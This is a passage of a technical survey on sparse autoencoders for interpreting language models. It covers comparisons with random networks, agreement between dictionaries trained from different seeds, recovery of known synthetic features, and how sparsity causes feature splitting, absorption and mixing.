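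The auto-interpretability score can even be higher for the simpler of two latents. A latent at layer 28 of the trained model fires on various pieces of the name "Procter & Gamble" and on the abbreviation "P&G". It seems to track a company under more than one name, which token identity alone can't explain. But its description mentions only short sequences of characters that look like fragments of words, not the company, and it scores 0.71, compared with 0.92 for the "hand" latent in a random network. If descriptions of latents in later layers often omit the pattern in this way, that would help explain why the trained model scores lower there.

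Trained networks also have many single-token latents, especially near the input. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, an analysis of 3.5 million latents from five models, found them concentrated in layer 0. In the trained Pythia-6.9B, a latent at layer 4 fires on "black" in the title *The Black Arrow*, in "Black America" and in "Black Panthers", and scores 0.99. It detects the word very well, but a latent from a random network could do so equally well.

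### Two comparisons that did separate trained from random

Bricken and colleagues' comparison of their one-layer model with a random-weights version seems to support the opposite conclusion, because auto-interpretability scores did differ between the two networks. Some of the random network's latents fired on single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". The rest fired on seemingly arbitrary subsets of recognisable contexts, such as computer code.

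The two results are largely compatible, since both teams found that random networks yield latents for tokens and few convincing latents for anything broader. They differ on whether an average score reveals this. Model size seems to matter here, since Heap and colleagues also saw a gap in their smallest model. The two teams also trained their SAEs on different activations. Bricken and colleagues used the neurons inside the model's single layer, while Heap and colleagues used the running total that each layer adds to, which includes the token's own embedding. Including the embedding could make token latents easier to find, though neither team tested this.

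In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied language models trained on transcripts of chess and Othello games. Researchers can list in advance the properties that a good dictionary for these games should contain, such as "there is a knight on F3", and check every latent against the actual position. Heap and colleagues report that SAEs in this work extracted meaningful structure considerably better from trained chess models than from random ones.

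They attribute the contrast to differences in the data. In language, a word such as "serendipitous" is rare and has its own meaning, so sparse patterns in the text tend to correspond to concepts. In chess, a useful concept such as a knight fork (one knight attacking two pieces at once) can be common, and no single token in the transcript represents it.

The scoring method also affects the results. In a chess transcript, a latent for "knight on f3" has to keep firing through later moves until the knight moves away or is captured. A latent that detects a single token cannot do this, so it scores low when tested on facts about the position. The fuzzing test measures only how well a description fits a latent, and a description of a single-token latent usually fits well. Scoring language models with random weights on facts that cannot be inferred from any single word would show how much of the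 difference in results is due to the test.

### From average scores to a single latent

The similar averages do not show that any particular latent in a trained model is an artifact. Two dictionaries can have the same average score when one contains only token detectors and the other also contains latents for companies and addresses. Heap and colleagues accept that some latents in trained models clearly come from learned computation, but they claim that a high average score is not enough to establish that a dictionary's latents do.

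To judge whether a single latent is evidence of training, it helps to know how often latents of the same kind appear in random networks. The published sample from Pythia-6.9B allows a rough estimate. Latents with an entropy below 0.1 and a score above 0.8, which accurately detect one or a few tokens, make up 4 of the 16 latents from the trained model (25%) and 22 of the 48 from the random networks (46%). Such a latent is no evidence of training, since it is at least as common in random networks.

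Latents with a score above 0.8 and an entropy above 0.4 again make up 4 of the 16 in the trained model, but none of the 48 from random networks, where the highest entropy is 0.37. Finding none in 48 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. If the true rate in the trained model is 25%, such latents are at least four times as common there as in random networks, which is moderate evidence by Poldrack's convention. The sample is small and the cut-offs are arbitrary, so the contrast between the two kinds of latent is more reliable than either ratio.

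Finding a latent for a concept is therefore weakest as evidence that the model represents it when the concept is close to a single word. A latent labelled "vegetables" or "black" would probably have appeared whatever the model had learned. The results from random networks weaken this evidence least for concepts that many different words express, or that depend on how words combine. For example, Templeton and colleagues found a latent for "code error", which no single token stands for.

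However, a latent with low entropy is not necessarily trivial. In a set of passages that all used the function name "bar", Templeton and colleagues' latent for addition would have an entropy of 0, even though it responds to what the function does. For a concept tied to one word, a better test is to keep the word and change the context. The "hand" latent would fail this test because it fires on "on the other hand" as readily as on a hand that holds something.

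Defenders of SAEs can also reply that the latents in random networks are not mistakes. A random network does carry information about which token it has received, so an SAE that finds a direction for "hand" has described that network correctly. Heap and colleagues grant that SAEs may be faithfully interpreting the simple computation a random network performs. This reply is sound if "represented" means "decodable", and perhaps even if it means "encoded". But it does not show that the model *learned* the concept, which is the inference that comparisons with random networks test. In studies of training, a latent already present at step 0 cannot mark when the model learned the concept.

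Random weights are only one null model. They do not test the dictionary, which *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* does by randomizing parts of the SAE and leaving the model trained. They also do not test whether the model learned the concept named in a latent's label. The Wikipedia latents in Heimersheim's example might come from what the model learned from other prose. A random network might then lack them, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the trained model had learned about Wikipedia. The right comparison for that claim is a model trained normally on everything except the concept, which takes much more compute to produce than random weights.

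## Whether dictionaries agree with each other and beat random ones

To see what the SAE contributes to a latent, researchers keep the trained model and change the dictionary. They train SAEs on the same activations from different random starts and check whether they find the same latents. So far, the dictionaries have agreed only in part. Researchers also check whether fully trained SAEs do much better than ones with parts left random. They clearly have on some tests but not on others, including some that researchers often use to argue that latents are meaningful.

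### Retraining from a different random start

A setting called the seed determines the random weights an SAE starts training with. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and the same text in the same order, changing only the seed.

Latents come in no particular order, so the first step was to pair them up. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which gives each latent in one SAE a different partner in the other and makes the average similarity of the pairs as high as possible. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions a and b:

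cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine between two directions is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. The matching algorithm was run once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time.

A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees, but random directions in hundreds of dimensions almost never come that close. The similarities also fell into a high group and a low group. EleutherAI, the research group to which both belong, reported in an earlier post that the 0.7 threshold excluded over 99% of the latents to which the two runs had given different partners.

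Dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, while dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. The earlier post reported 53% for a similar pair of Pythia dictionaries, so the exact share seems to depend on details of the run. Across nine Pythia dictionaries trained with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight.

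Many of the unshared latents had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model using that label could tell with 86.5% accuracy which passages activated the latent. The latent paired with it in the second SAE had a cosine similarity to it of 0.10 and a vague label about single characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose chose this pair for its contrast. Still, a researcher who had trained only the second SAE would probably have found no latent for these citations.

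Overlap fell as dictionaries grew and as more latents were active at a time, and it rose with longer training. ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 overlapped more than TopK ones, even at similar sparsity. Earlier studies had found that ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 shared over 90% of their latents, though those dictionaries were smaller.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the same thing latent by latent. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how many of the other dictionaries contained a close match for each latent, using the same threshold but only the decoder directions. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the dictionaries and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. They also compared other activation functions:

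| SAE type | L0 | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

ReLU dictionaries agree with each other the most but reconstruct the model's activations least accurately. More training doesn't remove the disagreement between TopK dictionaries, since the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues found that a TopK latent reappeared, on average, in about 75% of the other dictionaries, much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%. But the two teams used different models, and Gerasimov and colleagues used smaller dictionaries and did not require the encoders to match.

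### Why seeds disagree

Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the loss, which has many local optima, or solutions that no small adjustment can improve. The one an SAE reaches depends on its starting weights. Feature absorption could also produce different dictionaries, though Paulo and Belrose doubt it is the main cause.

Gerasimov and colleagues offer a more specific explanation. They built artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds found the other 80 almost every time, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs had found the plane, but many sets of directions can cover it, and each SAE learned a different set. Something similar seems to happen in GPT-2, where the unstable latents from different seeds spanned much the same region of activation space. They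 do not claim that this accounts for every unstable latent.

The unstable latents in GPT-2 also mattered less. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their labels more often described fragments of words. Removing unstable latents did little damage to reconstruction or to the model's predictions, even at four times the number of stable latents removed. The link with frequency was less clear in Paulo and Belrose's results, where the latents that fired most often had partners in all the other dictionaries and the rarest had none, but many unshared latents fired more often than shared ones.

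### What agreement can prove

Two dictionaries may share a unit because the model has it, or because the SAEs have the same objective, training text or starting point. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, SAEs with different seeds could all learn the same nine combinations even if the model doesn't have those combinations as units.

Shared initializations have already confounded some comparisons between SAEs. Another team, using a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind, reported that latents matched well between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. Paulo and Belrose then learned from DeepMind that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed, which probably contributed to the matches. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that a shared initialization also produced the apparent gain in stability of archetypal SAEs, a variant meant to give more consistent dictionaries.

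Disagreement between dictionaries doesn't prove error either. The 20 features in the plane were real by construction, yet individual latents for them usually did not reappear. A latent that only one dictionary contains may still capture something decodable from the activations. Its absence elsewhere counts against the stronger claim that this latent, rather than some other way of dividing the same region, is a unit of the model.

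Agreement is more useful for telling whether a latent depends on the model's training. Heap and colleagues found that latents in networks with random weights can still score well on interpretability, but when Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their count on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared. A latent that reappears across independent seeds is therefore harder to dismiss as a product of the text alone.

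The number of dictionaries a researcher has searched also matters. Suppose a latent for some concept appears in 5% of dictionaries. Searching one dictionary will probably miss it, but searching nine gives a 37% chance of finding it at least once, and searching fifty gives a 92% chance. A report that mentions only the successful search makes the latent look much more robust than it is. Reporting the share of searched dictionaries that contain the latent would be more informative.

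### One dictionary on nearly identical inputs

Even with a single dictionary, a small change in the text can greatly change which latents are active. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compared phrases such as "a shovel" and "a yellow shovel". Since a yellow shovel is still a shovel, one might expect the latents for "shovel" to stay active and others for "yellow" to be added.

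The team built 200 series of phrases by adding up to five adjectives to each noun, and looked only at the latents active on the noun. Adding adjectives typically switched off 20% to 60% of the latents that fired on the noun alone, with more switching off as each adjective was added. SAEs can avoid this in principle, since in a toy model with known features, sufficiently wide dictionaries mostly kept the latents for one feature active when a second was added.

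Some of the losses may be correct. A latent that responds to a noun directly after "a", for example, should turn off when an adjective comes between them. In other cases the information seems to survive elsewhere in the model. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer. On the noun itself, most of these had faded to near zero rather than becoming strongly negative.

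Bolik and colleagues found broadly the same pattern across several models and types of SAE. A latent that fires on a concept in one phrase may therefore not fire in a slightly longer one. Testing for a concept with a single sentence risks missing a latent that exists or labeling a latent too broadly.

### Recovering features known in advance

Agreement between dictionaries can't show whether either is correct. To test correctness, researchers need data whose features they already know. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues generated artificial activations in 100 dimensions, each by adding together about 20 directions from a list of 3,200. They trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so that a perfect dictionary was possible.

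In the easier version, every feature was equally frequent, and a feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, while BatchTopK recovered three out of 3,200. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs, which train smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one, also recovered almost none. These last three still explained about two-thirds of the variance, which a researcher working on a real model might have considered reasonable. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because its fixed limit on active latents allows fewer alternative solutions.

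In the more realistic version, the most frequent features were active on about 6% of the samples and the rarest on about three in a million. All four types of SAE now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

This happens because, on the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most frequent 8% of the features account for about 55% of all feature activity. An SAE that finds only those features can explain much of the variance, and its remaining latents can explain more of it by approximating mixtures of the other features.

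### Why frequent concepts get latents

The reconstruction error is an average over tokens. Suppose a concept is active on a share p of tokens and adds a direction of strength s to the activation. If the dictionary has nothing that can stand in for it, giving it a latent reduces the average error by roughly

saving ≈ p × s²

At a strength of 5, a latent for a concept that occurs once in a thousand tokens reduces the error by an average of 0.025 per token, compared with 0.000025 for a concept that occurs once in a million. The rarer concept would have to be about 32 times as strong for its latent to reduce the error as much. When latents are scarce, training therefore tends to assign them to common concepts, and a second latent for a common concept may reduce the error more than a first latent for a rare one.

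Rare concepts also give an SAE few examples to learn from. In a training run of 500 million tokens, a concept that occurs once in a million tokens appears about 500 times, while one that occurs once in a thousand appears about 500,000 times. This may help explain why the SAEs in the artificial test missed rare features even though they had enough latents for every feature.

The same reasoning fits what Templeton and colleagues saw in Claude 3 Sonnet, where common chemical elements had latents and rare ones did not. It also limits what one can conclude from a dictionary about which concepts most affect a model's answers. A latent for a rare concept that completely changes the answer reduces reconstruction error no more than a latent for an equally rare and equally strong concept that does not affect the answer. Because p is the concept's frequency in the SAE's training text, adding Wikipedia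 to that text could be enough to produce the latents in Heimersheim's example.

### A more realistic artificial test

Korznikov and colleagues' features were independent of one another, whereas concepts in language tend to occur together and form hierarchies. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial data with both properties. The data has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Most of the features are arranged in trees, so a feature for a dog breed, for example, could be active only when the feature for dogs was active. They recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents because they expect real dictionaries to have fewer latents than a model has features.

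Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then treated each latent as a detector for the feature it matched best and measured its F1 score, which is high only if a detector avoids false alarms and catches most real cases. The best type of SAE reached about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the correct answers averaged 0.974, so the information was in the activations, but the SAEs did not fully separate it. They conclude that SAEs have trouble even when every feature is a direction, which is the assumption behind SAEs. The small dictionaries make some mixing of features likely, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard that as part of the problem an SAE has to solve.

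Better reconstruction did not mean better latents here either. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick their active latents one after another, explained the most variance but recovered features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best despite reconstructing poorly.

But when Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four types of SAE on the same data, Matryoshka came last and TopK first. At an L0 of 20, the average cosine between a true feature and its nearest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. They kept the settings from their earlier test and used a different measure of recovery, and either could explain the reversal. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that Matryoshka SAEs did worse at low L0, apparently because many latents were dead. Both studies found that SAEs recover features imperfectly, but they differ on which type recovers them best.

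### Dictionaries with random parts

In a real model nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues turned to a different comparison. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B alongside three baselines in which some of the weights could not learn, or could learn only a little:

- In the Frozen Decoder, every latent keeps the random direction it starts with, while the encoder learns.
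- In the Soft-Frozen Decoder, directions can turn, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
- In the Frozen Encoder, the weights that determine what a latent responds to stay random, while its threshold and decoder direction learn.

They compared the dictionaries on four tests. The first measured the share of variance explained. The second measured interpretability by how accurately a language model could use a latent's label to predict which passages activate that latent. The third measured how well a probe could detect a concept, such as a person's profession or the language of a text, from the single most informative latent. Guessing scores 0.5 on the second and third tests.

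The fourth test was causal editing. Researchers used a trained mask to select which latent activations for "Paris" to replace with those for "Tokyo". They then checked whether the model placed Paris in Japan but still gave French as the language spoken there. The score averaged how well the edit changed the intended fact and how well it preserved the others.

These are the results for BatchTopK dictionaries with 73,728 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 160:

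| Dictionary | Variance explained | Interpretability | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | shown only in a graph | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | about 30% of latents above 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matched the fully trained SAE on every metric. The paper's summary says that the baselines match it, but the scores cited come from two different baselines. The probing score (0.69, against 0.72 for the trained SAE) comes from the Frozen Decoder, and the editing score (0.73, against 0.72) comes from the Soft-Frozen Decoder.

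### How random the baselines are

The Soft-Frozen Decoder did best overall, and it is also the least random. Each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, so it can turn by up to about 37 degrees. A direction that starts perpendicular to some feature of the model and turns straight towards it can reach a cosine of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with that feature. With 73,728 random starts in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the best-placed direction would start slightly closer to the feature and could reach about 0.67, just below the 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose accept as a match.

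Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature has almost no chance of lying within reach of any of these directions. This is right if the direction must align exactly with the feature, but a partly aligned direction can still carry much of what the SAE has learned.

They also tried stricter limits. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, a direction can turn by only 18 degrees and reach a cosine of about 0.31 with a perpendicular feature. The decoder still scored 0.68 on editing and 0.64 on probing. This supports their main point, because a dictionary evidently doesn't need close alignment with the model's features to do well on these tests. But a decoder frozen at the same kind of random start scored only 0.56 on editing and explained 43% of the variance, compared with 69% when its directions could turn by 18 degrees. Small turns in tens of thousands of directions therefore make a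 large difference, and the Soft-Frozen Decoder succeeds partly because it learns.

The Frozen Decoder is a stricter baseline, and it did clearly worse on reconstruction and editing. Its strong probing result is less surprising because probing depends on when a latent fires, which the trained encoder determines. The version in the table also drew its random directions from a distribution fitted to Gemma's activations, so even these directions contained some information about the model.

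The Frozen Encoder is the most relevant baseline for judging a latent by its label, because what its latents respond to is random. Only about 30% of them scored above 0.7 on interpretability, whereas the fully trained latents averaged 0.90. Yet the best single latent still detected concepts with 64% accuracy, an improvement over guessing about three-fifths as large as the trained SAE's. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, because among tens of thousands of latents some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. Finding a latent that predicts a concept moderately well is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has learned the concept.

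A defender of SAEs might reply that the model's features correspond to groups of latents. Korznikov and colleagues ran a limited test of this by giving the probe five latents instead of one. The trained SAE scored 0.85, and the three baselines scored between 0.72 and 0.80. The researchers consider this difference marginal, though it is larger than the difference with one latent.

### What the scores can distinguish

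Some of the close results may reflect the tests more than the dictionaries. On Llama 3 8B, one frozen dictionary failed completely, explaining none of the variance and scoring exactly 0.5 on probing. It still scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. An edit that changes nothing preserves every other fact, so a useless dictionary can score about 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma, every dictionary scored between 0.49 and 0.51. Near-ties in these settings are weak evidence about whether training helped.

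The paper's own statistics also show a larger gap than the word "match" suggests. In all 30 comparisons between a trained SAE and a frozen one, the trained SAE explained significantly more variance. It did significantly better on probing with one latent in 21 comparisons and on editing in 20. Each comparison used only three seeds, so the lack of a significant difference in the rest is weak evidence that there was none.

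Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", which is about as much as the evidence supports. If a partly random dictionary scores nearly as well as a trained one, the scores cannot show that the trained dictionary contains latents that match the model's features, though it may.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, by Chanin, comes closest to a reply, and it also finds fault with the tests. It examines SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs, by checking how much scores vary across repeated runs of a test on the same SAE, whether they track the recovery of known features, and whether they improve as an SAE trains. The check against known features includes randomized SAEs and a perfect one, which a useful test must be able to distinguish. Chanin concludes that researchers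 should stop using two of the tests, neither of which Korznikov and colleagues relied on, and that the others are noisier and less able to distinguish between SAEs than the field had assumed.

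## How sparsity splits, hides and merges concepts

Even a fully trained SAE can divide a model's activations differently than the model does. Its loss favors descriptions that use few latents, and the description that uses the fewest sometimes splits one concept into several, leaves gaps in a general concept, or merges two that tend to occur together. All three can happen even when the latents' labels look sensible.

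### Splitting in wider dictionaries

Where a small dictionary has one broad latent, a larger dictionary for the same activations often has several narrower ones. Researchers call this feature splitting. For example, Bricken and colleagues saw a latent for base64 split into three, one firing on letters, one on digits and one on encoded ASCII text.

The larger dictionary's separate latents for base64 letters and base64 digits don't show that the model itself has a concept of "digits in base64". The activations must differ between the two, or no latent could tell them apart, so the distinction is decodable. But suppose the model has one direction for base64 and another for digits in any kind of text. A base64 digit then activates both, and a small dictionary with a latent for each needs two latents to describe it. A larger dictionary has room for a single latent that points along the sum of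 the two directions and describes the digit by itself. The label "digits in base64" would fit that latent, although the model only combines two broader concepts.

The saving is the same as in the earlier example of coloured shapes. Joint latents should become more common as dictionaries grow, because covering combinations takes many more latents. Describing 100 nationalities and 100 professions separately takes 200 latents, while giving every pairing its own latent takes 10,000. A dictionary with a few hundred spare latents can cover only the most common pairings, but one with millions can cover them all.

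Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) investigated whether any dictionary size yields a set of units that is unique, complete and indivisible (*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*). They trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and added latents from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. A latent that reduced the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error carried information that the dictionary lacked. If the error rose, the smaller dictionary already captured that information, and the reconstruction now included it twice.

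Both kinds of latent were common. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these fired on the phrase "make sure". On text where it fired, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, compared with 0.29 for the larger one. Both dictionaries were for the same model, GPT-2, so a researcher who searched only the smaller one and found no latent for the phrase would have learned very little about the model.

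Other latents in the larger dictionaries each resembled several latents in a smaller one, as a latent that combined them would. To decompose such latents, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE represented each direction as a sum of about four of its 2,304 units. It split the latent for Albert Einstein into units for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E, and the latent for the Android operating system into units for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

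These breakdowns are informative. A language model given only the labels of a latent's parts picked the right latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resembled the latents of a small dictionary trained directly on GPT-2. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the unexplained variance may include what distinguishes Einstein from other German scientists. GPT-2 could also have a separate unit for Einstein whose direction points partly towards "scientist". The experiment makes an Einstein latent weaker evidence of an Einstein unit, but it does not show that GPT-2 lacks one.

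### How a general latent goes silent

Splitting is fairly easy to notice, because each narrower latent has its own label. Feature absorption is harder to spot because the general latent keeps its label but no longer fires in some cases where the label applies.

In a simple example, a model has two perpendicular directions of length 1, p for "starts with S" and c for the word "short". On "sun", the activation is p. On "short", it is p + c, because "short" also starts with S. An SAE with one latent for each direction reconstructs the activation on "short" exactly. Both latents fire at strength 1, so the sparsity penalty is 2λ.

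Now turn the second latent so that it points along p + c. That sum has a length of √2, so a latent whose direction has length 1 must fire at strength √2 to rebuild it. It can then rebuild "short" on its own, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The general latent has to stay silent on "short", or the reconstruction would contain p twice. An encoder that reads p − c achieves this:

on "sun": (p − c) · p = 1

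on "short": (p − c) · (p + c) = 1 − 1 = 0

The general latent still fires at full strength on "sun", while the second latent does not fire because its encoder responds only to c. The SAE still reconstructs both words perfectly, and its sparsity penalty on "short" is 29% lower.

Training can reach this solution gradually. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, proved that the SAE can slide from the first solution to the second with perfect reconstruction at every stage and a steadily falling penalty. Halfway there, the general latent's encoder reads p − 0.5c and the second latent points along c + 0.5p. The penalty on "short" is then 0.5λ for the general latent and 1.12λ for the other, or 1.62λ in total. (In their proof the second direction grows longer, so the penalty falls from 2λ to λ, but it also falls steadily if the direction keeps a length of 1.)

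Absorption depends on a hierarchy in which the specific concept never occurs without the general one. If the specific concept often occurred alone, the latent that combines the two would wrongly add the general concept to those tokens. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features in 50 dimensions. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only alongside another, the general feature's latent never fired while the specific feature was active. If the specific feature occurred alone 5% of the time, the general latent still fired when both were present, but at a strength of 0.67 instead of 1.

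BatchTopK SAEs do not penalize the strength of activations, but they also showed feature absorption, because using one fewer latent on one token lets the SAE use one more on another.

### Absorption in language models

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real SAEs by studying first letters, because they knew the correct letter for every token. Gemma 2 2B can name a word's first letter reliably after seeing a few examples. For each letter, the researchers trained a linear probe on the model's activations at the word being classified. They then compared the probes with latents from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, using dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

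The letter latents performed worse than the probes in every dictionary. The kind of error the latents made depended on L0. In dictionaries with few active latents, the letter latents seldom fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones. In dictionaries with many active latents, they missed fewer of the right words but fired more often on the wrong ones.

One latent at layer 3 appeared to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction was only slightly aligned with the probe for S (a cosine of 0.12, about a fifth of the first latent's), but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

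Switching off the "short" latent affected Gemma's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other latent. After the team removed the part of the latent's direction that lay along the probe, switching the latent off had no significant effect. Gemma was therefore using the first letter of "short" even though the latent that seemed to track that letter was inactive.

The team's absorption rate counts such cases automatically:

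1. Find the latents for a letter, starting with the best one and adding another if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. This step allows for ordinary splitting. One dictionary, for example, had separate latents for capital and lower-case L.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of these latents are silent, up to 200 per letter.
3. Estimate how much each active latent contributes to the model's preference for the right letter over the others.
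4. Count an absorption if the most important latent has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds that of the next latent by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of words that the probe correctly identifies as starting with the letter. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ones they trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. In Gemma, the rate was higher for wider and sparser dictionaries and showed no clear pattern across layers. It also varied so much between letters that no single percentage would be representative.

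The measure probably undercounts absorption in these dictionaries. It leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the main latent still fires weakly. It also stops at layer 17, because by about layer 18 Gemma has moved information about the first letter to the position where it will answer. But first letters may be unusually prone to absorption, since a word such as "short" always starts with S. Few words always involve deception, so absorption could be much rarer for a concept like that.

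When a latent does not fire, the model may still have recognised the concept, because absorption can leave that case to a more specific latent. Cunningham and colleagues' apostrophe latent missed "I'll", and Bricken and colleagues' Arabic latent missed "al-". Both may be examples of absorption, since another latent fired instead. Comparisons between checkpoints can mislead in the same way, because a general latent can stop firing on cases that specific latents take over, even though the model keeps the general concept.

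### Mixed directions

In the "short" example, the SAE rebuilt every token perfectly and only the penalty favoured the wrong latents. When a dictionary has too few latents to give each concept its own, the reconstruction error can also favour wrong directions. *Feature Hedging* (2025) studies this problem with pairs of artificial features.

Suppose a second feature occurs only alongside the first, on 20% of the inputs where the first is active, and the dictionary has one latent for the pair. Let the latent fire at strength 1 whenever the first feature is active and point along f₁ + a f₂. The squared error is a² when the second feature is absent and (1 − a)² when it is present, so the average error over these inputs is

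0.8a² + 0.2(1 − a)²

This is smallest at a = 0.2, where it equals 0.16, compared with 0.20 for a latent that points along f₁ alone. The best single latent therefore includes some of the second feature, in proportion to how often that feature accompanies the first.

*Feature Hedging* also tests a weaker correlation, in which the second feature occurs on 10% of the inputs without the first. The SAE still mixed the features when the sparsity penalty was weak, but not when it was 100 times stronger. A dictionary with room for both features learned them correctly despite the correlation. Widening a dictionary can therefore reduce hedging, although Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider dictionaries.

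More sparsity does not always help. *Sparse but Wrong* reports similar mixing in dictionaries that have a latent for every feature but too low an L0. Its simplest test used five features, each active on 40% of inputs, so two were active on average. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five. Another SAE, with an L0 of 1.8, started at the correct solution, but training moved it away. One feature was correlated with the other four, and the latents for those four all acquired some of its direction.

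When the researchers made the correlation negative, the four latents acquired a *negative* amount of the fifth feature's direction. Negative correlations are common in language, because most topics rarely occur together. A latent for French poetry might therefore contain a small negative amount of the "Harry Potter" direction.

In a larger test, with 50 features of which 11 were active on average, a dictionary trained at an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73. A dictionary with the correct directions had an error of 4.88 at the same L0. Researchers often rank SAEs by how well they reconstruct at a given L0, and here they would have ranked the correct dictionary below the incorrect one. Training at an L0 of 18 also mixed features, but many latents remained correct, whereas training at an L0 of 5 affected every latent.

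Nobody knows the correct L0 for a real language model. *Sparse but Wrong* proposes a rough way to estimate it. Latents that mix the same features have more similar decoder directions, and in the artificial tests the average similarity was lowest at the correct L0. For Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Small groups of latents were also best at detecting labelled concepts when L0 was near that value. Many public dictionaries have an L0 below 100.

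The gauge is better at ruling out bad L0 values than at finding the best one. On one layer of Gemma, the similarity barely changed over a wide range of L0. At another layer, an L0 of 750 seemed too high for some latents and too low for others.

Mixing weakens evidence that the model *uses* a concept more than it weakens evidence that the concept is decodable. A latent labeled "French poetry" may still fire mainly on French poetry even if its direction contains small amounts of other concepts. But a researcher who adds that direction to the activations also adds or subtracts those other concepts, and any of them could cause the change in output.

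### One continuous concept, many latents

Some concepts vary continuously, and a model may represent them along a curve instead of giving each its own direction. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues found such curves in Llama 3.1 8B (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, 2026). For example, the activations for days of the week formed a loop. Moving an activation along the loop from Wednesday to Thursday changed the model's output smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the position on the loop.

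An SAE can only add directions together, and training it for sparsity tends to split a curve across separate latents. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0 degrees. Four latents, two for the axes and two for their opposites, could describe any point on the circle. Tuesday, at about 51 degrees, would need one of them at strength 0.62 and another at 0.78, for a total of about 1.4. A latent that points straight at Tuesday needs a strength of only 1, so if the SAE has room for seven latents, the loss is lower with one for each day.

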